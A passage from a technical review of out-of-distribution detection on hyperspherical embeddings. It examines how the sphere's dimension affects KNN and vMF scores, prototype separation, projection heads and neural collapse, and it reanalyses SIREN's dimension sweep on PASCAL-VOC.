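In *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Ghosal, Sun and Li (2023) try to connect distance concentration to OOD detection. Like Sun and colleagues, they treat the KNN distance as an estimate of density, based on the k-th neighbour among N stored embeddings. A threshold λ on the true ID density divides the space into a dense region and a sparse one. With m coordinates, Δ(m) is the average true density in the dense region minus that in the sparse region, and Δ̂(m) is the same gap for the estimated density. Their Theorem 4.1 says that

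Δ̂(m) ≥ Δ(m) − O((k/N)^(1/m) + k^(−1/2)).

The letter O means that the error is at most some constant times the expression in brackets. The proof first shows that the estimated gap falls short of the true one by at most the error in the density estimates for the two regions. It then bounds that error using a result from *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation* (Zhao and Lai, 2020). The term (k/N)^(1/m) comes from averaging the density over the ball that reaches the k-th neighbour, which may be too wide, and k^(−1/2) comes from chance variation among only k neighbours.

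With k = 10 and N = 50,000, the width term is 0.34 at m = 8, 0.59 at m = 16, 0.88 at m = 64 and 0.996 at m = 2,048. If 50,000 points are spread evenly through an m-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the width term is the side length of a smaller cube that contains ten of them. At m = 2,048, this "neighbourhood" spans almost the full width of the cube. The chance term is 0.32 at every m.

Under the theorem, the best dimension can be an intermediate one. The error term grows with m, but the true gap Δ(m) may shrink if m is too small to keep the information that separates ID from OOD inputs. Suppose Δ(m) rises by 0.3 between m = 8 and m = 16, and by another 0.2 between 16 and 64. If the unknown constant is 1, the error term rises by 0.24 and then by 0.29, so the lower bound is highest at 16. If the constant is 0.5, the error term rises by 0.12 and then by 0.14, so the bound is highest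 at 64.

Neither Δ(m) nor the constant is known for a real network, so the theorem cannot be used to find the best dimension. It also gives only a lower bound on the gap, and the dimension that maximises the bound may not maximise the gap itself. Even without these problems, the theorem gives little reason to go from 2,048 dimensions to 64, because the width term falls by only 0.12. Most of the reduction in that term comes below 64 dimensions.

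Densities are also hard to compare across dimensions. The uniform density on the unit sphere is about 0.27 at d = 16 but about 10¹⁴⁹ at d = 256, because the higher-dimensional sphere has a tiny surface area. A constant that makes the error comparable with Δ(m) at one dimension may therefore be far off at another.

The proof weights both the sparse and dense regions by the ID density, so its averages over the sparse region describe unusual ID inputs, not OOD data. An unknown animal that lands in the middle of the horse cluster would fall in the dense region, so even a perfect density estimate would not help reject it.

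Zhao and Lai's bound also assumes that the density is bounded away from zero wherever data can occur and that it changes gradually. Under these assumptions, they prove that no method's worst-case error can shrink faster than N^(−1/(d+2)). Halving this quantity at d = 16 would take about 260,000 times as much data. By that standard, even SIREN's 16 dimensions are too many. But KNN scores work well on image features with 512 or 2,048 coordinates, so real features must be much easier than the worst case, or ranking inputs must not require accurate density estimates.

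### Training with part of the feature

Ghosal and colleagues also propose a method, Subspace Nearest Neighbor (SNN), that makes each class depend on only some of the coordinates. An ordinary classifier multiplies every coordinate of the feature by a class weight and adds the products to get that class's output. SNN adds only the s largest products. The output for "dog" might then depend on coordinates that respond to tails and noses, while the output for "bird" depends on others. The network trains with the usual classification loss on these partial sums.

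Unlike a projection head, SNN masks existing coordinates instead of learning new combinations of them, and it does so only when computing class outputs. Its KNN score still uses the whole normalised feature, which has 342 coordinates in the DenseNet-101 network used for the main experiments. SNN therefore measures distances in a space of the same size as before, so any improvement must come from how training changes the features.

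On CIFAR-100, average FPR95 over six OOD datasets fell from 47.21% for KNN on an ordinary network to 31.25% for SNN. AUROC rose from 85.27% to 90.76%, and accuracy on the known classes rose from 75.14% to 75.59%. The gain was smaller on a ResNet-50, where FPR95 fell from 53.05% to 46.01%. For the Mahalanobis score on DenseNet-101, FPR95 fell only from 56.93% to 55.05%. The KNN comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the ordinary network used k = 200 and SNN used k = 20. However, SNN's results changed little over moderate values of k.

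The researchers then varied the share of coordinates that each class could use on CIFAR-100.

| Share kept | 5% | 15% | 25% | 35% | 55% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates out of 342 | 17 | 51 | 85 | 119 | 188 | 256 |

Detection was best at 25% and got worse at 5%, though every setting beat KNN on the ordinary network. This fits the idea that a middle size works best, but the best share varied. Using random-noise images as a stand-in for OOD data, Ghosal and colleagues selected 25% for DenseNet-101, 5% for ResNet-50, and 35% for a ResNet-101 trained on 100 ImageNet classes.

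The choice of coordinates mattered more than their number. When each class used a random 25% of the coordinates, FPR95 was 42.21%, about five points better than the ordinary network, but AUROC was slightly worse at 84.97%. Choosing the least relevant 25% raised FPR95 to 63.96%. Unit dropout, which randomly switches off coordinates during training, gave 62.98%. The experiment is good evidence that training with relevant coordinates helps detection, but weak evidence that a space with fewer dimensions does.

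### Features that use few of their dimensions

The theory of distance concentration is stated in terms of the number of coordinates, but a network's features may vary in far fewer directions. Placing a flat sheet of points in a 256-dimensional space does not change the distances between them. Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, prove the converse of Beyer and colleagues' result, giving conditions under which neighbours remain meaningful however many dimensions there are. They apply it to data whose coordinates all depend on a set of hidden factors and are therefore not independent. This seems to describe a network's features better than independent random coordinates do.

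*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) found that in classifiers trained on images from a single domain, with C classes, the C − 1 directions of greatest variance typically held about 80% to 95% of the total variance. If a 256-number feature had 20 classes, and the top 19 directions shared 90% of the variance equally while the other 237 shared the rest equally, the participation ratio, a common measure of effective dimension, would be about 23. Reducing such a feature to 16 or 32 coordinates might change the distances much less than the drop from 256 suggests.

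Clustering also preserves the contrast between near and far points. On CIFAR-10, CIDER's embeddings were about 21° from their class prototypes, and the prototypes were about 88° apart. If embeddings scatter independently around their prototypes, two members of one class are typically about 0.5 apart and members of different classes about 1.4 apart. Points scattered evenly over a sphere with 128 coordinates would nearly all be about 1.4 apart.

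However, a low effective dimension does not always help detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* argues that the directions with the most variance dominate KNN distances, even if they do not help separate ID from OOD inputs. An unknown object that differs only in a low-variance direction then looks like ID data. The paper makes the same criticism of the Mahalanobis distance, but this is less convincing because that score divides by the variance and so gives low-variance directions more weight. In either case, the problem comes from how the features are distributed across their dimensions, and removing more dimensions could make it worse.

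### Near-perpendicular directions can help

Adding dimensions makes random points more equally distant, but it also makes them less likely to fall near a known class. Suppose a detector accepts any input within 60° of a prototype. The region around one prototype covers 25% of the ordinary sphere (d = 3), about 2% at d = 16, and about 0.001% at d = 64. With 20 prototypes, the detector would accept a random direction up to 41% of the time at d = 16, but about 0.02% at d = 64.

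This benefit depends on the embeddings of OOD inputs pointing in directions unrelated to the known classes. Those of noise or an unfamiliar texture might, but a giraffe probably activates some of the same patterns as a horse. Extra dimensions will not move the giraffe's embedding away from the horse prototype unless the network uses them to represent the difference between the two animals. Near-perpendicularity is therefore more likely to help with far-OOD data than near-OOD data.

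### Keeping the dimensions and shrinking the volume

*VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates* (Ascarate, Lebrat et al., 2026) keeps a high-dimensional sphere but confines the ID data to a very small part of it. The method uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image to a short vector and reconstructs the image from it. Training a standard VAE pushes these vectors toward a Gaussian distribution, which in high dimensions spreads them almost evenly over a sphere. The normal points then form no dense group from which an anomaly could be separated.

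The method describes each n-coordinate vector by its length and n − 1 angles, and trains the network to make all the angles small. Normal images form one dense group if their classes are unlabelled, or a separate group for each class, around a different axis, if they are labelled. The anomaly score is the average distance to the three nearest training vectors.

Shrinking all the angles reduces the volume very quickly. For small angles, multiplying every angle by 1 − t multiplies the volume by (1 − t)^(n(n−1)/2). In Ascarate and colleagues' interpretation, a vMF method shrinks only the angle to the prototype, which multiplies the volume by (1 − t)^(n−1). For n = 20, a 1% reduction in every angle cuts the volume by 85%, while the same reduction in only the angle to the prototype cuts it by 17%.

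The table shows their results in per cent with CIFAR-10 as ID data. The far column averages results over five OOD datasets, and the near column uses CIFAR-100.

| Method | Far FPR95 | Far AUROC | Near FPR95 | Near AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own KNN baseline | 90.3 | 59.9 | 90.0 | 61.5 |
| VAE, one angle compressed | 54.7 | 79.8 | 61.1 | 77.4 |
| VAE, all angles compressed | 20.2 | 91.8 | 23.2 | 89.5 |
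| KNN, published results | 29.15 | 94.55 | 58.34 | 87.90 |

Compressing all the angles helps their network greatly, and its near-OOD FPR95 is very low. But their KNN baseline is barely better than chance, while the published one works well, so their small network may be unusually dependent on compression. The version with one compressed angle also doesn't represent vMF methods well, since CIDER reached an FPR95 of about 13% on the same far-OOD datasets. On a harder test, which involved telling ten ImageNet classes from similar unknown ones, such as golf balls from tennis balls, compressing all the angles lowered FPR95 only from 82.3% to 78.8%.

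The method also worked without class labels, though less consistently. On images from a Mars rover, AUROC rose from 0.664 for KNN on a standard VAE to 0.764 with full compression. On galaxy images it rose from 0.741 to 0.789, but FPR95 got slightly worse, from 77% to 80%. With 200 dimensions, each training pass through the data took 32% longer, and the extra time grows with dimension.

Volume compression may have a similar effect to reducing the dimension. If every angle is 30°, the coordinates of a unit vector begin 0.87, 0.43, 0.22 and 0.11, each about half the one before. Almost all of the vector's length is then in the first few coordinates, and the rest hardly affect the distances. The sphere keeps all its dimensions, but the ID data effectively occupy only a few of them. The main results do not include a standard VAE with fewer dimensions, so they do not show whether compression works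 better than choosing a smaller d.

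## What is lost when the sphere has too few dimensions?

A sphere with fewer dimensions may make some scores more reliable, but it has less room to keep the known classes apart. It also gives the projection head fewer coordinates to represent how an unfamiliar object differs from those classes. The loss of room is slight at the dimensions that SIREN and CIDER use. The lost information about unfamiliar objects is harder to measure and probably matters more.

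### Room for the classes

The number of classes C and the dimension d determine how far apart the class prototypes can lie. On a circle (d = 2), three prototypes can all be 120° apart, but 20 evenly spaced prototypes are only 18° from their neighbours. On the ordinary sphere (d = 3), four prototypes can all be 109.5° apart, at the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

The equilateral triangle and the tetrahedron are regular simplices, in which every pair of corners is equally far apart. No arrangement of C points can beat a simplex, because the squared length of a sum of unit vectors cannot be negative:

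0 ≤ ‖μ₁ + … + μ_C‖² = C + Σ_{i≠j} μ_iᵀμ_j.

The last sum has C(C − 1) terms, so the average cosine is at least −1/(C − 1). The closest pair has the largest cosine, which cannot be below the average. The closest pair is therefore as far apart as possible when every pair has a cosine of exactly −1/(C − 1). The points then form a regular simplex, which spans C − 1 dimensions and so fits in d dimensions only if C ≤ d + 1.

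With d + 2 or more prototypes in d dimensions, some pair must be at most 90° apart. This follows from Radon's theorem, which says that any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls (the smallest convex regions containing them) share a point v. Since v is a weighted average of each group, its squared length is a weighted average of the cosines between prototypes in one group and prototypes in the other. A squared length can't be negative, so at least one of those cosines must be zero or positive, which means that pair is at most 90° apart.

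Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026), in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, use a sharper result that Rankin proved in 1955. From C = d + 2 up to C = 2d, the largest possible minimum angle between points is exactly 90°, and beyond 2d it is smaller. The optimal arrangement for C = 2d is the orthoplex, which has a point at both ends of every coordinate axis and is an octahedron in three dimensions. *Uniquely optimal codes of low complexity are symmetric* (2020) notes that removing up to d − 2 points from an orthoplex leaves an arrangement that is still optimal. For example, removing one corner of an octahedron does not let the other five all move more than 90° apart.

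Beyond 2d there is no general formula for the best angle, but the Levenshtein bound, which *Upper Energy Bounds for Spherical Designs of Relatively Small Cardinalities* (2018) describes, sets a limit. If no pair has a cosine above s, and s is small and not negative, the bound simplifies to

C ≤ d(1 − s)(2 + (d + 1)s) / (1 − d s²).

At s = 0 this gives Rankin's limit of 2d. For C = 20 and d = 8, s must be at least 0.065, so the closest pair is at most 86.3° apart. The table applies these results to the datasets in this report.

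| ID data | Classes C | Dimension d | Best possible smallest angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | 20 | 8 | At most 86.3° |
| PASCAL-VOC | 20 | 16 | 90° |
| PASCAL-VOC | 20 | 19 or more | 93.0° |
| BDD100K | 10 | 64 | 96.4° |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 128 | 90.6° |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 128 | At most 87.9° |

With too few dimensions, the classes can't be spread as far apart, but the differences are small. Going from 19 dimensions to 16 reduces the largest possible separation between the PASCAL-VOC classes by 3°. Trained networks often fall short of the largest possible separation anyway. CIDER's ten CIFAR-10 prototypes averaged about 88° apart, although 96.4° was possible.

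A few degrees of separation between prototypes also make little difference to the training loss. Suppose that κ = 10 and that an embedding lies exactly on its own prototype. If the 20 class prototypes form a simplex, the correct class gets a probability of 99.95%. Even if all 19 other prototypes were only 86.3° away, it would get 99.8%. Crowding doesn't explain SIREN's settings either, since SIREN uses four times as many dimensions for BDD100K as for PASCAL-VOC, even though BDD100K has half as many classes.

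Crowding becomes serious in very low dimensions. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, measure separation by the distance from a prototype to the convex hull of the others. For 20 classes, the best value is 1.05 when the prototypes form a simplex, 1 for d from 10 to 18, and only 0.05 on a circle. They estimate that the dimension needed for a given separation grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of classes. By that estimate, increasing the number of classes 50-fold, from 20 to 1,000, requires only about 2.3 times as many dimensions.

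Prototypes can be far apart on average and still be crowded. The total squared distance between them reaches its maximum whenever they sum to zero, although Zou and colleagues state that this happens only in a simplex. For example, 20 prototypes spaced evenly round a circle reach the maximum. The loss that DHE uses to spread its prototypes avoids this problem because it compares every pair with the simplex angle.

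### Close neighbours and spare dimensions

The corners of a simplex are all equally far apart, so it makes no difference which class gets which corner. Placement matters when the sphere has too few dimensions for a simplex, because some classes have to be closer together than others. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with only two feature coordinates on cars, trucks, cats and dogs. The best arrangement is a square, in which each class has two neighbours at 90° and one class opposite. In all five training runs, cats and dogs became neighbours. When the researchers fixed cats and dogs at opposite corners, accuracy was 89.95%, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the two arrangements in which they were neighbours.

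Putting similar classes side by side therefore helps classification. It may hurt OOD detection by narrowing the gap between those classes, where a similar unknown animal, such as a fox, would fall. The experiment did not test this.

Alcala and colleagues show that, if every embedding sits on its prototype, the loss for 20 classes at d = 16 is lowest when the prototypes form four simplices at right angles to one another. At low temperatures, the best arrangement is one simplex of 14 points and three pairs of opposite points. At high temperatures, it is four simplices of five points. At τ = 0.1, the first arrangement has the lower loss under their formula, but the difference is less than 0.0001, so it would hardly affect which arrangement training produces.

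Both arrangements use all 16 dimensions. At d = 64, a simplex of 20 classes uses 19 dimensions and leaves 45 free, and the ten BDD100K classes leave 55 free. An unknown object could stand out in these free dimensions even if it resembled a known class in all the others. Losing them may matter more than reducing the angle between prototypes by a few degrees.

### An outlier on a missing axis

Suppose a network describes each animal with three numbers. The first is 1 for horses and −1 for cows, the second is 1 for anything with four legs, and the third measures stripes. Horses are then (1, 1, 0), cows are (−1, 1, 0), and a zebra, which is not a training class, is (1, 1, 2). Normalising these vectors puts horses and cows 90° apart and the zebra 55° from the horses.

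Suppose a projection head with d = 2 keeps only the first two numbers. Horses and cows are still 90° apart, so classification is still perfect, but the zebra now has the same embedding as the horses. No score computed from this embedding can reject the zebra without rejecting horses too.

A different head with d = 2 could output the first number and the sum of the other two. Horses and cows would stay where they were, and the zebra would move to (1, 3), 27° from the horses. But this head would give a striped object without legs, (1, 0, 1), the same output as the horses. Every linear map from 256 numbers to 16 has at least 240 independent directions in which the feature can change without affecting the output.

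Neither horses nor cows have stripes, so both heads have the same loss and training does not favour the second. The gradient for a weight in the head's first layer is proportional to that weight's input, and the input for stripes is always zero during training. The weight therefore keeps its random starting value, unless training includes weight decay, which shrinks all weights towards zero.

Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, work out which features a simplified network keeps. The network has two linear layers of width p, the second of which is the head, and is trained to give altered copies of the same image similar representations. It keeps p features and gives all others zero weight. It favours features that are strong and that survive the alterations, whether or not they would help to recognise an outlier.

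The head also exaggerates the differences in weight between the features it keeps. A feature with weight γ before the head has weight γ² after it, so weights of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.81 and 0.09. A weak sign that an object is unfamiliar could therefore weaken further, even if the head does not remove it. Xue and colleagues show that, in nonlinear networks, the layer before the head can learn features that are completely absent after it. This may be why Sun and colleagues detected OOD images better from the layer before the head than from the head's output. However, SIREN differs from the simplified network because its encoder also learns from the detector's usual losses.

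### What the data-processing inequality implies

The data-processing inequality is a general statement about this kind of loss. Let O record whether an object is ID or OOD, let h be its feature, and let r be the embedding that the head computes from h. Then

I(O; r) ≤ I(O; h),

where I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The reason is simple. Any detector that uses r can be copied by one that starts from h and computes r itself, so the best possible detector on h is at least as good as the best possible detector on r.

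Removing irrelevant coordinates may still improve a KNN score, even though it adds no information, because the score is not the best possible detector. It gives every coordinate the same weight, so irrelevant coordinates can obscure useful ones. The inequality also does not require any information to be lost. If the features of real objects vary in only a few directions, 16 numbers may be enough to describe them.

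The main limitation of the inequality for choosing d is that it compares two stages of the same network. Networks trained with d = 8 and d = 64 have different encoders, and the first network's embedding is not computed from the second's, so the inequality does not show which of them detects outliers better. Because the head trains together with the encoder, the encoder may also stop computing some information, and a larger d would not restore it.

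Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, study a loss of this kind in networks whose training images all come from one domain, such as satellite photographs or tissue slides. If every training image is a tissue slide, knowing that an image is one does not help to classify it. They prove that a network loses all information about the domain if its training keeps only what it needs to predict the class. This is an idealised description of training, but their experiments show a large effect in practice. The table gives the average FPR95 on ten datasets for the pretrained image model DINOv2, before and after they trained it further to classify the images in each dataset.

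| Features and score | Unknown classes from the same domain | Images from other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Original DINOv2, KNN | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2 after further training, KNN | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| DINOv2 after further training, Mahalanobis | 62.5% | 18.5% |

Further training on the known classes helped to separate them from similar unknown classes, but it made images from other domains much harder to reject. The feature had the same number of coordinates before and after this training, so a high dimension did not prevent the loss. Yang and colleagues get most of the benefit of both models by using the original DINOv2 to filter out images from other domains and the further-trained model to score the rest. With KNN scores, this combination had an FPR95 of 65.2% for unknown classes and 3.2% for other domains.

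But poor detection does not prove that the information is gone. On kidney tissue, a ResNet-50 accepted 79.2% of images from other domains with an energy score, 31.6% with KNN and 3.8% with Mahalanobis. The feature must still have contained a lot of information about the domain that the energy and KNN scores failed to use. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not measure this information directly.

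### Does neural collapse help or harm detection?

Long training can also remove the variation within each class. Papyan, Han and Donoho named this effect neural collapse in 2020. Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, list its four parts:

- All features of a class converge to their mean.
- The class means form a simplex around their common centre.
- The classifier's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as the class mean.
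- The classifier's constant terms become equal, so it assigns each input to the nearest class mean.

This pattern needs at least C − 1 dimensions and equally common classes. Ordinary classifiers often don't reach it because they can reduce their loss by making features longer without improving the angles between them. On the sphere, length is fixed, and full collapse is the only arrangement that minimises the usual loss. Koromilas and colleagues reached at least 95% on their measures of collapse with two losses designed for the sphere. SIREN's and CIDER's losses also encourage collapse, though CIDER's test embeddings were still about 21° from their prototypes.

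Researchers disagree about whether collapse helps OOD detection. Supporters argue that tight clusters leave more empty space for unfamiliar inputs. *MahaVar* (2026) bases a score on how much an input's Mahalanobis distance varies from class to class. A collapsed ID input is very close to one class and equally far from all the others, so an input with a different pattern may be OOD. Full collapse requires training well past zero training error, but *MahaVar* notes that similar patterns appear earlier. *BootOOD* (2025) also treats collapse as useful, but warns that many collapse-based methods assume a large angle between ID and OOD inputs.

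*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) provides the most direct evidence in favour. The study trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes, using one loss term to prevent collapse in the encoder and a fixed projection head to encourage it afterwards. In a VGG17 network, average FPR95 on eight OOD datasets fell from 87.62% before the head to 65.10% after it. Across the network's layers, the degree of collapse correlated with OOD detection at 0.77. But the head's more collapsed output was worse for learning new classes, with an error of 66.36% against 41.85% for the encoder's output, which suggests that it had lost detail about unfamiliar images.

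These comparisons do not isolate the effect of collapse, because the layers also differ in position and in how they were trained. The paper's tests of different head designs fit the explanation less well. A lower collapse measure in the table means less scatter within classes relative to the distances between them.

| Head on VGG17 | Collapse measure | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, two fixed layers | 0.393 | 65.10% |
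| One layer | 0.375 | 87.37% |
| Wider layers | 0.320 | 69.73% |
| Trainable layers | 0.498 | 74.00% |
| No length normalisation | 0.579 | 68.93% |

Both heads with stronger collapse than the standard head were worse at detecting OOD images, and the one-layer head was far worse. In a small vision transformer, the full method lowered FPR95 from 90.17% to 83.16% even though collapse became slightly weaker. Other properties of the head must therefore matter too.

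*Don't Collapse Your Features* reports that detection got worse with CenterLoss, a training term that pulls each feature towards its class centre. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that collapse can make networks miss outliers with a simple structure, because it compresses most of the variation into the directions that separate the classes.

The two sides interpret the same experiment differently. Haas and colleagues (2022) found that normalising features to unit length improved OOD detection. Harun and colleagues say it helped because it causes collapse early in training. *Beyond the Class Subspace* cites the same work as evidence that features close to collapse harm detection and that normalising partly undoes this harm.

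Both sides could be right about different outliers, because collapse describes only where the training classes go. Tight classes make it easier to detect an outlier that lands between the class points, but one that lands on a class point, like the zebra in the example, is impossible to detect however tight the classes are. Collapse also limits the benefit of a larger d. Fully collapsed classes occupy C points that span C − 1 dimensions, so the other dimensions are empty during training, and nothing in the loss ensures that unfamiliar objects will land there.

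### Linear and nonlinear heads

The zebra example shows that two heads with the same d can preserve different information. SIREN provides a practical test, because Du and colleagues also trained it on PASCAL-VOC with a linear head. Each pair of numbers gives the results with MS-COCO and then OpenImages as OOD data.

| Score | Head | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| vMF density | Linear | 82.85 / 83.69 | 71.73 / 66.82 |
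| vMF density | Nonlinear | 75.49 / 78.36 | 76.10 / 71.05 |
| KNN | Linear | 67.03 / 72.11 | 78.02 / 72.42 |
| KNN | Nonlinear | 64.77 / 65.99 | 78.23 / 74.93 |

The nonlinear head also had a large advantage with the vMF score on OpenImages, so the choice of head mattered more for that score than most of SIREN's other settings. With KNN, the nonlinear head's advantage in AUROC was negligible on MS-COCO but 2.5 points on OpenImages.

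Du and colleagues attribute the improvement to the more expressive hypersphere that a nonlinear head gives. Both heads first map the feature linearly to 16 numbers, and the nonlinear head then discards the negative ones, so it cannot be letting more of the feature through. It may instead select more useful directions, change what the encoder learns, or arrange the same information better. A better arrangement would explain why the vMF score improved more than the KNN score, since only the vMF score needs each class to form a single round cluster. The gain with KNN on OpenImages suggests that the heads also differ in what they preserve.

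Both layers of this head have width d, which complicates any experiment on d. Reducing d to 8 also leaves only eight numbers in the hidden layer, and some of these will be zero for any given object. Du and colleagues attribute SIREN's weaker detection at d = 8 to information loss, but that loss could occur in the hidden layer rather than on the sphere. A head with a wide hidden layer and an eight-number output would help distinguish these explanations, but the SIREN paper does not test one.

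## What happened when the sphere dimension was varied in an object detector?

The most direct evidence on d for an object detector comes from Du and colleagues, who trained SIREN on PASCAL-VOC with five sphere dimensions from 8 to 80. They scored objects with KNN and used two kinds of OOD data, the usual set of 930 MS-COCO images and the PASCAL-VOC validation images with speckle noise, which makes each pixel randomly brighter or darker in proportion to its value. The table shows the results in per cent, with the ordinary Deformable DETR for comparison.

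| d | AUROC, MS-COCO | AUROC, noisy images | FPR95, noisy images | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77.74 | 64.95 | 76.31 | 60.4 |
| 16 | 78.23 | 73.45 | 69.29 | 60.8 |
| 32 | 77.9 | 70.32 | 75.53 | 58.1 |
| 64 | 76.86 | 69.47 | 74.55 | 58.7 |
| 80 | 76.76 | 72.29 | 69.09 | 58.2 |
| Ordinary detector, 256-number feature | 62.15 | – | – | 60.6 |

A dimension of 16 gave the highest AUROC on both OOD sets and the highest mAP. Du and colleagues recommend a range of 16 to 64, where they say performance is stable. They attribute the weaker results at d = 8 to considerable information loss, and say that too large a d makes training unstable.

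The figures only partly support this reading. On MS-COCO, AUROC at d = 8 was just 0.5 points lower than at d = 16, and higher than at 64 or 80. It fell more within the recommended range, by 1.4 points from 16 to 64. The noisy images fit the claim about information loss much better, since d = 8 was 8.5 points worse than d = 16. But d = 80, which is outside the range, did better than both 32 and 64 on these images and had the lowest FPR95 of all.

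The range also looks less stable when we consider accuracy on the known classes. mAP was at least two points lower at dimensions 32 and 64 than at 16, although Du and colleagues write that the range properly maintains mAP. At the two smallest dimensions, mAP stayed within 0.2 points of the ordinary detector's.

The Spearman correlation between two rankings runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. It is 0.3 between the AUROC rankings of the dimensions on MS-COCO and on the noisy images. Two random rankings of five items have a correlation at least this high about a third of the time. Both OOD sets rank d = 16 first, but without it the correlation is −0.4, so there is little agreement on the order of the other four dimensions.

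The dimension also had a small effect compared with SIREN's overall improvement. At d = 80, AUROC on MS-COCO was 14.6 points higher than the ordinary detector's, which is about 91% of the improvement at d = 16. Most of SIREN's gain therefore doesn't depend on a very low-dimensional sphere and probably comes from its training loss. A SIREN network with d = 256 would be a better test, but the sweep stops at 80.

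### Variation between training runs

Du and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs in the sweeps. For their main results at d = 16, they report standard deviations over three runs of 0.2 points for AUROC on MS-COCO and 0.1 points for mAP. Judged against those deviations, the decline in AUROC from d = 16 to d = 64 is too large to be chance.

Du's 2025 thesis repeats the numbers from both sweeps and adds no new dimensions, but it also lists a rerun of the main experiments. The rerun at d = 16 had an AUROC of 78.72% on MS-COCO, 0.49 points higher than the original result. The gap between d = 16 and d = 8 in the sweep is also 0.49 points, so it could easily be chance. On BDD100K with MS-COCO as OOD data, the rerun had an AUROC of 85.89%, against 86.56% originally. That difference is almost seven times the reported standard deviation of 0.1 points, which suggests that the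 reported standard deviations understate how much results vary between runs.

Du and colleagues also varied β, the weight of SIREN's loss, while keeping d at 16. The results give a rough idea of the variation on the noisy images.

| β | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, noisy images | 73.21 | 72.36 | 70.49 | 73.45 | 71.22 | 68.37 |
| FPR95, noisy images | 69.72 | 71.09 | 76.20 | 69.29 | 70.41 | 77.20 |
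| mAP | 60.2 | 59.2 | 59.8 | 60.8 | 58.9 | 56.0 |

FPR95 jumps by seven points between β = 1.0 and β = 1.5, although one would expect a gradual change in β to have a gradual effect. When Du and colleagues varied k in the KNN score, which requires no retraining, AUROC rose steadily to its peak at k = 10 and then fell steadily. Some of the irregularity in the β sweep is therefore probably random variation from retraining. If so, results on the noisy images aren't a reliable way to rank dimensions 32, 64 and 80. The result for d = 8 is more convincing, because its AUROC of 64.95% is lower than any value in the β sweep.

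The lower mAP above d = 16 is also unlikely to be pure chance, since all three networks scored between 58.1% and 58.7%, and the thesis rerun at d = 16 reproduced the original 60.8%. However, a network with d = 16 and β = 2.0 reached only 58.9%, so mAP can be about this low without a large sphere.

### What else changed with the dimension?

The sweep also changes the width of the head's hidden layer, which might explain the poor result for d = 8 on noisy images. The head grows from about 2,100 adjustable weights at d = 8 to about 27,000 at d = 80.

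The starting concentration is a less obvious problem. Du and colleagues start every class at κ = 10, but the same κ describes a much looser class when d is large. The table shows the average cosine to the prototype at κ = 10, and the κ needed for a fairly tight class with an average cosine of 0.9.

| d | Average cosine at κ = 10 | κ for an average cosine of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.70 | 34 |
| 16 | 0.49 | 72 |
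| 32 | 0.29 | 148 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 299 |
| 80 | 0.12 | 375 |

This affects how κ changes during training. For an object of class y with embedding r, the derivative of SIREN's loss with respect to that class's κ is

∂L/∂κ_y = −(1 − p(y | r)) (μ_yᵀr − A_d(κ_y)),

where A_d(κ) is the average cosine that κ implies in d dimensions. The object pushes κ up if its own cosine exceeds this average, and down otherwise. At the start of training, a horse with a cosine of 0.4 to the horse prototype would lower that class's κ at d = 8 or 16 but raise it at d = 32 or more.

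When Du and colleagues fixed κ for all classes at d = 16, raising it from 10 to 20 lowered AUROC on MS-COCO from 77.67% to 76.21%. That drop of 1.5 points is about as large as the one between d = 16 and d = 80. A higher κ might therefore explain part of the decline at large d, but this is a hypothesis, because the paper does not report the κ values learned in training.

The starting value may also keep κ from reaching a suitable level. SIREN trained on PASCAL-VOC for 50 epochs in batches of eight, or about 103,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.0002 that dropped to a tenth of that after epoch 40. Its optimiser, Adam, usually changes a parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each step. If κ used the same learning rate as the network, it could rise by only about 17, to about 27. At d = 80, a κ of 27 implies an average cosine of only 0.31, so the density model could not describe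 a tight class.

A fairer sweep would start every network at the same average cosine. To match the average of 0.49 at d = 16, κ would have to start at about 5 for d = 8 and about 51 for d = 80.

The sweep uses the KNN score, so it cannot test Du and colleagues' argument that a small sphere makes vMF estimation tractable. There is only weak evidence that the vMF score becomes less reliable as d grows, because the networks with d = 16 and d = 64 were also trained on different data. In Du and colleagues' main results, the score's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on both OOD sets for PASCAL-VOC (d = 16), but 0.5 and 1.2 points for BDD100K (d = 64). In the thesis rerun on BDD100K, the vMF score's AUROC on OpenImages was also 2.4 points lower.

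Training itself showed little sign of instability at d = 64. The BDD100K network had the same mAP to one decimal place in all three runs, and its AUROC with KNN varied by at most 0.4 points.

Finally, each dimension produces a different detector, which may propose different boxes. Montoya and colleagues found that a Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL-VOC drew no box above its confidence threshold on 35.8% of the MS-COCO OOD images, compared with 32.6% with VOS training. A change in training can therefore alter which objects count towards AUROC, so the values for d = 8 and d = 80 may be based on partly different objects.

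### How can a side branch lower mAP?

The sphere dimension can affect mAP only through the 256-number feature h, which the projection head shares with the layers that predict classes and boxes. During training, the gradient that reaches this feature is

∂(L_cls + L_loc)/∂h + β Jᵀ ∂L_SIREN/∂r,

where J is a matrix with d rows and 256 columns that describes how the embedding r responds to small changes in h. The second term changes the decoder and encoder that compute the feature, and so changes what the prediction layers receive.

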